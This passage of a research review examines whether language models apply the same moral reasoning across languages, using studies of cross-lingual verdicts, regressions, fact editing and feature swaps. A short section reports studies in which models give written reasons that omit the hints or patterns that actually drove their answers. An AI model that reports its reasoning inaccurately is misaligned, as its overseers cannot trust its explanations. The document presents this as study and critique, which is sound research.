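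An accurate translation can still describe a situation that readers of the other language would understand differently. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' dilemmas is whether Rajesh may hide his meat-eating to rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood. A Hindi reader may know such neighbourhoods, while a Russian reader may need an explanation of what is at stake. *Geometry of Values* (2026) describes its Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese translations as controlled linguistic variants that test whether results carry over to another language, not whether the dilemmas have the same moral meaning in another culture.

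*MET* (2026) criticises multilingual benchmarks for directly translating culture-specific items without adapting them, and introduces a benchmark meant to capture local norms and intuitions. Adapted cases are more realistic, but they change the facts of the case as well as the language. If a model gave different verdicts in English and Hindi, it might be correctly applying the same moral abstraction to two different situations.

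## What stated reasons and patterns of verdicts reveal

A count of matching verdicts doesn't show why a model gave them. Without looking inside the model, researchers can learn more by reading the reasons it writes or by checking, across many cases, which features its verdicts vary with. Farid et al. and Li et al. each did both and concluded that a model's verdicts change with the language more than its moral considerations do.

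An example from Farid and colleagues shows that a model can give the same verdict in two languages for different reasons, or different verdicts for similar reasons. Someone says they usually exercise with their trainer but stopped because she is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model judges whether this explanation is reasonable. In English, it accepted the explanation because the trainer's overwork was a fair and relevant factor. In Russian, it accepted the explanation because such breaks may show that the trainer is inefficient. In Arabic, it rejected the explanation for a reason similar to the Russian one, that the trainer could no longer train people effectively.

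### Do the verdicts diverge?

Farid and colleagues tested 13 models, with 2 billion to 70 billion weights, on four sets of moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. MoralExceptQA and ETHICS come from English sources and CMoralEval from a Chinese one, and a translation model translated each into the other languages. UniMoral needed no translation because its dilemmas and human judgments come from speakers of all six languages.

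Farid and colleagues scored the models' verdicts with weighted F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the cases that people gave a certain label and rarely applies that label to other cases. The weighted version averages the F1 scores for all labels, giving common labels more weight. On UniMoral, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They also scored highest in English on the datasets from English sources. On CMoralEval, a Chinese dataset, they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and higher in English than in Chinese. Farid and colleagues conclude that language changes the models' moral judgments, and that neither translation nor the origin of the human labels can fully explain the differences.

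These scores are weaker evidence of changed verdicts than they seem. UniMoral compares a model's verdicts in each language with the judgments of people who speak that language, so a model with identical verdicts in Russian and English would get different scores if Russian and English speakers disagreed. Something like this probably happened. Farid and colleagues also counted changed verdicts directly, and on UniMoral the models' verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed from each other in only 9% to 13% of cases, although the scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.57. Even that count is hard to interpret unless the three languages have the same dilemmas. On the translated English sets, English verdicts differed from Spanish ones in 18% of cases, from Russian ones in 20% and from Chinese ones in 21%.

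The Hindi scores may have little to do with morality. If two labels are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer gets a weighted F1 of 0.33, which is almost exactly the Hindi result on UniMoral. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.93 in Hindi on the ETHICS questions about justice but only 0.13 on those about duties, where guessing would give about 0.5. A faulty prompt, or answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, would explain this better than a change of moral outlook between two sets of Hindi questions. The Hindi reply in the trainer example, for instance, contained no usable verdict.

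### Do the reasons converge?

Farid and colleagues had a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, score how much each of ten ethical frameworks influenced the rationales that Qwen3.5-27B wrote. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five of the six languages, at between 0.38 and 0.56. In Hindi, deontology led with 0.38. The grader also looked for fifteen reasoning steps, such as identifying the people affected, and found a broadly similar mix in every language. Farid and colleagues concluded that changing the language changes models' verdicts but "does not correspondingly localize the moral abstractions they apply".

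Some of this convergence comes from the prompts, which for most of the question sets told the model which kind of ethics to use. For one part of ETHICS, the Hindi prompt casts the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and asks which of two options is better for overall well-being. For another part, the Chinese prompt explains that deontology concerns duties and rules. A model that simply followed such instructions would produce a similar mix of frameworks in every language. It would also often apply an ethical framework, one of the two most common steps in all six languages.

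The grading adds uncertainty. An expert checked 40 rationales, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi. The grader's scores for each framework were off by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. If the ten scores add up to 1, the average score is 0.10, so an error of 0.14 is large. The check did not cover the other four languages. All the rationales came from one model, so the result may not hold for the other twelve models.

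More basically, the ten frameworks are much broader than the considerations that decide a case. The invented model described earlier condemns harm used as a means in English and harm by personal force in Hindi. If it reported its reasons accurately, it would cite a rule against a certain kind of killing in each language, and a grader would label both rationales deontological. Two utilitarian rationales against the push can likewise rest on different consequences, such as people living in fear and the effect on the workman's family.

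### What the regressions found

Farid and colleagues also tested whether the same moral concerns predict the verdicts in each language. They used a dictionary that scores English words for how strongly they suggest care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity (another name for purity), and translated it into the other five languages, which gave every scenario five scores. For each language, they then fitted a regression, a formula that uses the five scores to predict whether the models will call an act permissible. A positive coefficient for a concern means the models tend to be more permissive when the wording suggests that concern.

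If the models applied the same considerations in every language, the coefficients should be similar across languages. Over 264,897 verdicts on translated cases, they were similar in English, Russian and Chinese, where care and fairness were associated with permissible verdicts, and loyalty, authority and sanctity with impermissible ones. The other languages differed. In Hindi, loyalty was strongly associated with permissible verdicts (+1.15) and sanctity was strongly associated with impermissible ones (−1.58). In Spanish, fairness was associated with impermissible verdicts (−0.58) and authority with permissible ones (+0.93).

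A second set of regressions used UniMoral, which pairs each dilemma with a profile of human moral values from the questionnaire by Atari and colleagues. Care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. Fairness had a negative coefficient in English and a positive one in Spanish. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the values had a significant effect. Farid and colleagues say these results show little evidence of a shared value structure.

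That is hard to reconcile with the claim about moral abstractions, unless "does not localize" has a narrow meaning. It could mean that the models' values in Hindi don't resemble those of Hindi speakers, or that the models use the same values in Hindi as in English. The regressions give some support to the first reading and, if anything, count against the second. A model could have different priorities in Hindi and Spanish without either set resembling the local population's, in which case its abstractions would be neither localized nor shared.

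But the regressions are too crude to show that the abstractions differ. A translated dictionary can give the same story different scores in Hindi and Spanish, which would change the coefficients even if the verdicts were identical. When Farid and colleagues translated the dictionary entries back into English, their similarity to the originals averaged 0.81 for Hindi but only 0.68 for Arabic. The first set of regressions also pools tasks that require different kinds of judgment. In one part of ETHICS, for example, the model has to say whether a character displays a certain trait, not whether an act is permissible. The UniMoral regressions use only 194 dilemmas per language. Their questionnaire measures people's values, so the profiles seem to describe the people who judged a dilemma and not the dilemma itself. It would be surprising if these profiles predicted the choices of a model that never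 saw them.

### Tracing the reasons to training text

A model might give matching rationales in different languages because it copies matching texts from its training data. Farid and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2-32B, a mostly English model whose training data researchers can search. They used OLMoTrace to find passages in that data that match the model's output word for word. About 3.1% of the words and word pieces in its English answers overlapped with such passages. On UniMoral, the figure ranged from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. Correct and incorrect answers had the same overlap, so copying did not seem to improve accuracy. Farid and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it.

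The 3% figure may be low partly because of how the overlap was measured. The measure is called span density, and the study's settings included a "span-density cap of 0.05". If the cap works as its name suggests, the overlap could not have exceeded 5% however much the model copied. More importantly, a model that had memorised the usual verdict on the footbridge push separately in English and Russian could reword it in each language, with almost no overlap and no common rule.

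Farid and colleagues also found that about 97% of the web pages matching English answers were in English, and 85% of those matching Spanish answers were in Spanish. They infer that similar moral abstractions emerge from different training texts. But a word-for-word search on a Spanish answer will find mostly Spanish text, wherever the model learned its morals. If its view of loyalty came from English essays, the search would miss them. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that such matches don't establish that a document caused a judgment. The inference also combines evidence from two models, since the similar rationales came from Qwen3.5-27B and the training texts belong to OLMo-2-32B.

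### Separating the language of the story from the language of the reasoning

When a model judges an English story in English and its Chinese translation in Chinese, it switches both the language it reads and the language it reasons in. Li and colleagues varied the two separately. Nine models judged each story under four conditions, including English stories with Chinese reasoning and Chinese stories with English reasoning. The stories were 847 Reddit posts, as in their earlier study, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval.

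Let Y(story, reasoning) be the percentage of stories in which a model blames the writer. The effect of each language is the average change in that percentage when only that language changes:

story effect = ½ × ( |Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| )

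Suppose a model blames the writer at these rates:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40% | 32% |
| Story in Chinese | 43% | 33% |

The story effect is ½ × (3 + 1) = 2 percentage points, and the reasoning effect is ½ × (8 + 10) = 9 percentage points.

Reasoning language has a larger effect than story language in every set of results. On the Reddit posts, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.16 points and an average story effect of 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.88 and 3.34. A repeat of the Reddit test with Google Translate and eight of the models gave 7.79 and 3.35. The exact sizes are uncertain because the rates that the paper lists for individual models on the Reddit posts give larger averages, about 11.3 and 7.2 points.

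Changing the reasoning language also changed other things, though. To get Chinese reasoning, Li and colleagues told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which might also prompt it to imitate a Chinese person's opinions. In a small test with 30 stories and three models, they asked for answers in Chinese but with the same moral standards as in English, which removed between 12% and 33% of the changed verdicts. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long in characters, though each Chinese character carries more meaning. Some models ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Ernie, a Chinese model with by far the largest reasoning effect, followed it 37% of the time on the Reddit posts and never on the Chinese dilemmas. Among the six models that nearly always followed it, the two effects were closer, at 5.17 and 3.54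 points.

### What an average hides

The effect formulas use average rates, in which opposite changes cancel out. The paper's counts of individual verdict changes suggest a different conclusion from its headline result. Averaged over the nine models, changing only the story language altered 18.3% of verdicts on the Reddit posts, and changing only the reasoning language altered 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% for story language and 13.1% for reasoning language.

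Changing the language of reasoning can move the average verdict more than changing the language of the story, even if both changes alter the same number of verdicts. Suppose changing the reasoning language alters 18 verdicts in 100, making 13 more lenient and five harsher. The average moves by 8 points. If changing the story language also alters 18, but 11 move in one direction and seven in the other, the average moves by only 4. Reasoning in Chinese seems to shift verdicts more consistently in one direction, usually towards leniency, but the language of the story matters about as much for whether a particular person gets the same answer.

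The table shows how three models' results on the Reddit posts changed when both languages switched from English to Chinese. The first three columns of figures come from Li and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming the English and Chinese results cover the same posts.

| Model | Blamed the writer in English | Blamed the writer in Chinese | Verdicts that changed | Changed to blame | Changed to no blame |
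|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 15.6% | about 9% | about 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.0% | 28.8% | 21.0% | about 8% | about 13% |
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9% | 30.9% | 36.5% | about 6% | about 30% |

Claude's average moved by only 2.1 points, but about 130 of its 847 verdicts changed.

Verdicts that changed with the story language also changed with the reasoning language far more often than chance would predict. This overlap would be expected if most changes occur in close cases, where almost any disturbance can change the verdict. It would be less expected if Chinese stories and Chinese reasoning each introduced its own moral considerations.

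### A threshold shift or changed priorities?

A model that blames fewer people in Chinese might show only a threshold shift, or its priorities might have changed. Li and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a regression for each model under each condition:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁ × care + β₂ × equality + …

P is the probability that the model blames the writer. Five language models scored how much each of seven moral concerns guided the writer, from −2 (the writer acted against it) to +2 (it was the writer's main principle). There are seven because Li and colleagues split authority into authority within the family and authority in society. The coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on measure how much each concern affects the verdict, and the intercept β₀ measures how likely the model is to blame the writer when all the scores are zero. Li and colleagues call the set of coefficients the model's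 moral fingerprint.

In a pure threshold shift, only the intercept changes. Ernie came close to this on the Reddit posts. Its intercept fell from +0.218 in English to −0.939 in Chinese, which lowers the probability of blame from 55% to 28% for a story with scores of zero. Its coefficient for care was nearly the same in English (−0.759) and Chinese (−0.801). In both languages, each extra point for care roughly halved the odds that Ernie would blame the writer.

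The other models' fingerprints were also fairly stable. Li and colleagues ranked each model's coefficients under each condition and found an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. They concluded that the models change how harshly they judge but not what they prioritise.

This is the best evidence so far that the language can change verdicts without changing moral priorities. But a rank correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence when only seven items are ranked. Swapping the first concern with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth changes six of the seven ranks but still gives a correlation of 0.89. Fingerprints can also be similar across models. Care had a clearly negative coefficient for all nine models in all four conditions. To show that a model's Chinese fingerprint reflects its own English priorities, a researcher would have to find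 that it resembles the model's English fingerprint more than it resembles other models' fingerprints, as Huang and colleagues did with individual judgments.

If a model only became more lenient, every changed verdict would go from blame to no blame. Most of Ernie's did, but Claude's went in both directions almost equally, so a change in leniency alone cannot explain them. In a larger comparison by Li and colleagues, which held the story language fixed and changed only the reasoning language, 67.9% of the changed verdicts went from blame to no blame and the rest went the other way. Those changes could be noise on close cases, or the model could have given more weight to a different consideration. The fingerprints can't separate these explanations because they describe averages over hundreds of stories and predict individual verdicts only moderately well. Given one story that a model condemned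 and one that it didn't, the regression picks out the condemned one about 77% of the time in English.

The scheme of seven concerns is also too coarse to show which rule a model applies. Means and force are both ways of causing harm, so both come under care, and the invented model could have the same fingerprint in English and Hindi even if it applied a different rule in each. The scores for the seven concerns are also uncertain. Three of the five models that produced them were among the models whose verdicts the regressions explain. When two people scored 40 deliberately difficult cases, the models' median was within one point of the people's average at least 78% of the time, but agreement on purity was poor for some of the models.

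Li and colleagues also seem to contradict their main finding. They write in their discussion that models do not adopt a different moral framework in Chinese, but in their conclusion they write that reasoning language "activates genuinely different moral frameworks on identical facts". They base the second statement on three cases, chosen because the verdict changed between languages and the moral concerns in the story seemed to change a lot. In one of them, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their apartment because of medical debts, to stop showering together. In English, the model blamed her for placing a needless restriction on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it said that homeowners may set basic rules and that sharing a shower can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

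The two statements are compatible if priorities are stable on average but change in some cases. However, the three cases don't show that the reasoning language caused the changes, because the language of the story changed too. The mention of Chinese family culture may also come from the instruction to be a native Chinese speaker. And the claim about frameworks assumes that the written reasons led the model to its verdict.

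### Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

Models sometimes write reasons that leave out what actually influenced them. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions for models that reason at length before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

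Models may also depend on their written reasoning more in some languages than in others. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning short or inserted errors to see whether the answer changed. They found that the models relied on the reasoning to varying degrees. If a model's English reasoning guides its verdict but its Hindi reasoning has little effect, then similar rationales in the two languages are evidence only about the English verdict.

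Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on moral verdicts. They compared 13,017 pairs of answers in which the same model judged the same story, reasoning once in English and once in Chinese. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of all pairs, and still differed in 14.5% of the quarter with the most similar reasoning. When the final explanations were also among the most similar, the figure fell to 2.9%.

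That fall does not show that the reasons drive the verdicts, because the model gave its verdict before writing the explanation, as the answer format required. A defence of the writer will naturally differ from a criticism, whatever produced the verdict. The reasoning that came before the verdict is more relevant, and its similarity made much less difference.

The trainer example has a related problem. In its Arabic rationale, the model wrote that the trainer can no longer train people effectively, which sounds like a good reason to stop exercising with her, but it judged stopping unreasonable. The model may have misunderstood the question, or its verdict may not have depended on the reason it gave. Either way, the rationale is a poor guide to which moral consideration the model applied.

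### Grading the reasoning apart from the verdict

One response is to evaluate the reasoning on its own. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts, most with doctorates. Each criterion covers one thing a good answer should do or avoid, such as mentioning a particular person's interests, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weights determine the score.

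The criteria are meant to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. To test this, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a significant difference, though a sample of 30 could miss a modest bias. Good reasoning about a hard case can therefore support either verdict, so a model could reason equally well in English and Hindi while reaching different verdicts.

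A model could get the same score in two languages by meeting different criteria, so equal scores would not show that it used the same considerations. Comparing results on individual criteria would be more informative. Over a third of the criteria concern whether the answer identifies the relevant considerations in the particular scenario, which is much more specific than a label like "utilitarian". If a model's English rationales regularly mentioned that the workman never agreed to the risk and its Hindi rationales never did, its scores on a criterion about consent would differ between the two languages.

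*MOREBENCH* evaluates only what a model writes. For many commercial models, the available record of their thinking is a model-generated summary that may leave out steps that affected the verdict.

### Reasoning back to the abstraction

Similar reasons are therefore weak evidence of a shared abstraction. The invented model could write in both English and Hindi that Joe may not use the workman as a means, because people usually write that about the footbridge, even if its Hindi verdict depended on force. Different reasons are also weak evidence of different abstractions. Most people in Hauser and colleagues' study who treated Ned and Oscar differently could not explain why, and people who share a principle may explain their verdicts quite differently.

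Differing verdicts are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a second invented model scores acts the same way in both languages, adding 3 points if the harm is a means and 2 if it involves personal force. It calls an act wrong at 3 points or more in English, but only at 4 or more in Hindi.

| Case | Points | English verdict | Hindi verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | wrong | wrong |
| Trapdoor | 3 | wrong | permissible |
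| Collision | 2 | permissible | permissible |
| Switch | 0 | permissible | permissible |

In both languages, the model gives the same weight to whether harm is intended as a means and whether it is caused by physical force. Only its threshold for condemning an act differs. A researcher who saw only the verdicts would probably conclude that the model follows a different rule in each language, because the English verdicts fit the means rule exactly and the Hindi verdicts fit a rule that condemns harm only when both conditions are met. Asking for ratings instead of yes/no verdicts could reveal the shared weights, because the model would put the four cases in the same order in both languages.

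## Whether models share internal representations of facts, grammar and arithmetic across languages

Verdicts and rationales are both outputs, so researchers can only infer from them what the model computed. For facts, arithmetic and grammar, researchers have studied the computation more directly by changing a model's weights or hidden states in one language and checking what happens in another. These subjects are easier to study than morality because their questions, such as where someone was born, have correct answers.

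### Editing a fact in one language

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) compared how often a model knows a fact in two languages with how often it uses the same stored information for both. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and had models complete sentences such as "Alan Turing was born in the city of". The main models date from 2022 and 2023 and have about seven billion weights each.

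Their first measure is consistency. For two languages A and B:

consistency = facts the model gets right in both A and B / facts it gets right in A

For the second measure, they edited the model, changing some of its weights so that it gave a chosen wrong answer in language A, for example that Turing was born in Cairo. Then they asked about the same fact in language B:

sharing = edits that produce the same wrong answer in B / edits that succeed in A

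If editing the fact in English also changes the Hindi answer to Cairo, both answers probably depend on something the edit altered. If the Hindi answer is still London, the two answers may have matched before the edit without relying on the same stored fact.

BLOOM, a model built to be multilingual, averaged 36% consistency but only 8.4% sharing between languages with different scripts, the highest figures of any model tested. Even if every edit that carried over concerned a fact BLOOM knew in both languages, edits would have carried over for about 23% (8.4 out of 36) of the facts on which its answers matched. Consistency and sharing were both much higher between languages with the same script, where Mistral 7B, a mainly English model, averaged 54.7% and 37.6%.

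Consistency and edit transfer can rank language pairs in opposite orders. Models were more consistent between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic-script ones (Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian), but edits carried over better among the Cyrillic-script ones. Higher agreement between these languages therefore didn't indicate more sharing.

### Separate storage or a narrow edit

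An edit may fail to carry over to another language because the model stores the fact separately in each language, or because it stores the fact once and the edit missed the shared part. Two of the three editing methods treat certain middle layers as a memory, in which the model uses a key (its representation of Turing) to look up a value (London). The edit attaches a new value to the key that the English sentence produces. If the Hindi spelling of Turing's name produces a slightly different key, the Hindi question may still retrieve London, even though both languages use the same memory.

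Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have several pathways to an answer and that they mainly edited the middle layers. Their three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, but all three changed those layers and so may have missed the same things. They also counted an edit as carried over only if the model wrote exactly the expected wrong answer, so a model that couldn't spell Cairo in Hindi would fail regardless of how it stored the fact.

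This makes a successful transfer better evidence than a failed one. Random damage to the weights is very unlikely to make a model name Cairo in Hindi, so the 8.4% that transferred probably reflects something shared, but the other 91.6% is ambiguous.

One result that doesn't rely on edits suggests that models store facts separately for different languages. On average, four models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best single language. A model that can name a birthplace in Russian but not in English doesn't have equal access to that fact in both languages. Some of the gap between these percentages could come from lucky guesses, since testing in 13 languages gives a model 13 chances, and some could come from trouble retrieving a fact that the model stores centrally.

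### Facts that appear in the training text twice

A model can give the same answer in two languages without storing the fact in a shared form, if its training text states the fact in both. Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to distinguish this duplication from shared storage. They first asked models 88,334 factual questions about well-known people, places and things. Claude 3 Sonnet contradicted its English answer 20.6% of the time when asked in German and 43.5% of the time when asked in Hindi.

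They then invented 2,063 people, places and things, so that no model could have read the facts about them before, and trained an older multilingual model, XGLM-4.5B, on questions and answers about them. Each fact appeared in only one of four forms: English, German, Hindi, or Hindi in Latin letters. They then asked the model about it in the other three. Contradictions were least common between English and German, more common between English and Hindi in Latin letters, and most common between English and Hindi in its own script.

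Arora and colleagues concluded that when a model's answers about real facts agree across distant languages, the likely reason is duplicated training text. This would also explain why BLOOM was fairly consistent across scripts even though few edits carried over. But the inference is indirect, because they didn't search any model's training data for duplicates. The model also learned the invented facts in a short period of extra training, and such facts may transfer less well between languages than facts that appear repeatedly in its original training data.

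If they are right, duplication also becomes a more likely explanation for matching verdicts on the footbridge dilemma, because that dilemma, like a famous fact, is widely known.

### Swapping features in arithmetic problems

Bogdanov and Huang gave five small models 250 school arithmetic problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese and, for each model, kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages. This left between 60 problems for Llama 3.2 3B and 202 for Qwen3 4B. On these problems, each model's answers agree across all six languages, so any difference between the models must be in how they compute the answers.

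The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer they studied and counted how many of its 128 active features were the same in two languages. In Llama, 4% to 6% were the same, a little more than the roughly 1% expected if the active features were picked at random from all 12,288. In the two Qwen models, the share rose from 11–15% to 50–62% in later layers, and in Gemma 3 4B it was 87% to 96%. The models differed this widely even though they all answered correctly in six languages.

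A feature that is active in both languages doesn't necessarily do the same thing in both. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang swapped feature values between, say, the French and Chinese solutions to one problem:

1. They took a hidden state from the French solution and one from the Chinese solution, at the same distance from the end.
2. They broke both states down into features and found those that were active in both.
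3. In the French state, they gave these features their Chinese values and left everything else alone, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture.
4. They ran the model on from there and compared its prediction for the next word with its prediction before the swap.

They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) ),

where p(w) is the probability of word w before the swap and q(w) is its probability afterwards. It is 0 if nothing changes. If a model were choosing between two words, and the swap lowered the first word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence would be about 0.23.

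The table groups the layers of all five models by how many features two languages shared. Sixteen of the 17 layers in the last row are Gemma's.

| Features in common | Number of layers | Average KL | KL per shared feature | Most likely next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 37 | 0.198 | 0.0124 | 15.2% |
| 15% to 60% | 24 | 0.426 | 0.0080 | 28.2% |
| Over 60% | 17 | 1.581 | 0.0138 | 32.5% |

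Swapping more features causes a larger total change, so Bogdanov and Huang divide the change by the number of features swapped. Even after this adjustment, swapping a feature in Gemma was about as disruptive as swapping one in the layers with the least sharing. Gemma used nearly the same features in every language, but their values in one language often didn't work in another.

Two controls tested whether the shared features carry information about the particular arithmetic problem. One used donor values from a different problem. The other used values from the right problem but shuffled them among the shared features. If the features carry such information, both controls should disrupt the model more than an ordinary swap, and they did in 25 of 28 comparisons. One of the three exceptions was in Gemma, where values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive (0.0081 per feature)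 than values from the same problem in another language (0.0088). Many of Gemma's shared features may therefore have little to do with the particular problem.

Among the most consistently shared features, Bogdanov and Huang mostly found ones that responded to punctuation at the end of an answer, the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es") and words that begin a new step. These features respond more to the layout of a solution than to the calculation. In moral questions, the features that English and Hindi share most reliably might likewise respond to a verdict being due rather than to the reason for it.

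### Similar is not the same as interchangeable

Hidden states in two languages can have a similar geometry without being interchangeable. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are likewise perfectly correlated, but a heating system designed for Celsius will go wrong if someone enters a Fahrenheit reading.

Bogdanov and Huang tested this by training a second set of autoencoders to produce similar features when a model worked on the same problem in different languages. This raised the geometric similarity between languages at nearly every layer, by up to 0.67 in Llama on a scale from 0 to 1. But swapping features became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers. Those 39 included every layer in the Qwen models and 7 of the 17 in Llama, but none in Gemma.

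The second set of autoencoders also gave different amounts of sharing for the same language models. In Qwen3 4B, the range across layers rose from 13–51% to 24–69%. A figure like "51% shared" therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, and some of the gap between Llama and Gemma may come from how well each autoencoder fits. For some layers of Llama and Phi-3-mini, which autoencoder performed better depended on the scale chosen for the hidden states.

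Failed swaps, like failed edits, are ambiguous. The researchers aligned the solutions by counting back from the end, so a state from the French solution may have come from a different step of the calculation than its Chinese counterpart. A model could also keep one quantity in two formats and convert between them later, as a person can use both Celsius and Fahrenheit for the same temperature. Such a model would fail the swap test but, on the dispositional reading, still apply the same abstraction.

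### Grammar

Some of the best causal evidence for shared internals comes from grammar. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied number agreement ("the man is", "the men are"), pronoun gender, and questions such as "I know what she saw". They used four models, the largest with 3.4 billion weights, and 15 languages, though not every language has all three constructions.

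They looked for a single direction in the hidden state that controls the choice. For number agreement in English, they took a state b from a sentence about one man and a state s from the matching sentence about several men, and replaced b with

b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here a is the direction, with length 1, and s·a and b·a are the positions of the two states along it. The formula moves b to the position of s along a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The researchers adjusted a until the replacement made the model favour "are" over "is". They then applied the direction they found in English to sentences in Italian, Russian and other languages.

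In all four models and all three constructions, directions learned in one language shifted the choice in others significantly more than they did in the controls. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated, ungrammatical continuations, and another tested a direction from one construction on the other two. To check whether the directions merely matched words with their translations, the researchers ran further tests that kept the sentences but changed the words to be predicted. The directions still had an effect in other languages.

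At every sentence position the researchers tested, directions transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more. Directions also transferred between languages with different scripts, but how well they transferred varied widely. Whether a model shares a representation of a moral consideration between English and Hindi may therefore also be a matter of degree. A direction found in English might have a strong effect in German and a weak one in Hindi.

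Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more because they have fewer weights, as the argument from economy predicts. They found no significant effect of size. This counts a little against the argument, but they tested only four small models, which differed in training data as well as size.

The method also reveals only part of a mechanism. It can show that one direction carries the difference between singular and plural in two languages, but not that the model handles number the same way in both. Arabic, for example, also has a dual form for exactly two things, and a direction learned from English singulars and plurals would not reveal how the model represents it.

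### Translation

Finding the same feature in many languages is much easier than finding one that has the same effect in all of them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B for features that make a model start translating. They searched in four settings, including English to Chinese with English instructions and Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions. In each model, 22 features passed their tests in all four settings.

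The researchers then doubled or removed each feature's activity and scored the translations automatically. If a feature prompts translation, scores should rise when it is doubled and fall when it is removed. Only one feature in each model had both effects consistently. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The feature also improved translation in all 23 language combinations the researchers tried.

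Most of the other features had small effects, or effects that helped in one setting and hurt in another. Removing one feature in Gemma 3 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it also lowered the score, so the feature affected the output but did not simply turn translation on or off.

A moral study that relied on the first step alone could report 22 features shared between languages even if only one of them had the expected effect in each language. On the causal reading, the other 21 would be poor evidence that the model applies the same abstraction.

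### Whether representations depend on the script

English and Hindi differ in script as well as language, and script seems to matter a great deal for facts. The results of two 2026 studies differ on how much script matters in general.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, compared ordinary text in Hindi and other languages with the same text in Latin letters. They tested Llama and Gemma models with up to nine billion weights, and measured overlap as the number of units active in both conditions divided by the number active in either (Jaccard similarity). For languages that don't normally use Latin letters, the overlap between the two versions was typically below 0.3, and the Latin-letter version's overlap with English was close to zero. The larger models could still translate the Latin-letter text fairly well,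 so the low overlap wasn't just a failure to understand it.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The features activated by the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activated 100 features, the same sentence in the two scripts would share about 73 and unrelated sentences about 44. Rewording a sentence in one script changed the features slightly more than changing the script did, giving a similarity of 0.54. The similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model, with 270 million weights, to 0.65 in the largest, with 27 billion.

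The disagreement comes largely from what each study counted. Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond mainly to one language or script. They would have excluded a unit that responded to harm in every language, so the low overlap can't show that such units don't exist. When they replaced the activity of units specific to ordinary Hindi with typical values from English, the model began writing in English. These units seem to help determine the output language, a role one would expect to depend on the script.

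Karne counted every active feature, which suits the question about moral abstractions better. But the study used only 30 sets of sentences and one family of models, and it didn't test whether the shared features affect what the model does. Serbian is also an unusually favourable case because both scripts are in everyday use and correspond almost letter for letter, so a model has many chances to learn the match between them. English and Hindi differ in vocabulary and grammar as well as script, so the Serbian result can't be extended to them without further tests.

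### A neutral space or an English one

A representation that English and Hindi share may still be an English one. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that when models trained mostly on English receive a prompt in another language, their intermediate states often decode into English words. This suggests that the model is working in English, but a language-neutral concept of a dog might also decode into "dog", because a state has to decode into some word and the model has seen that one most often.

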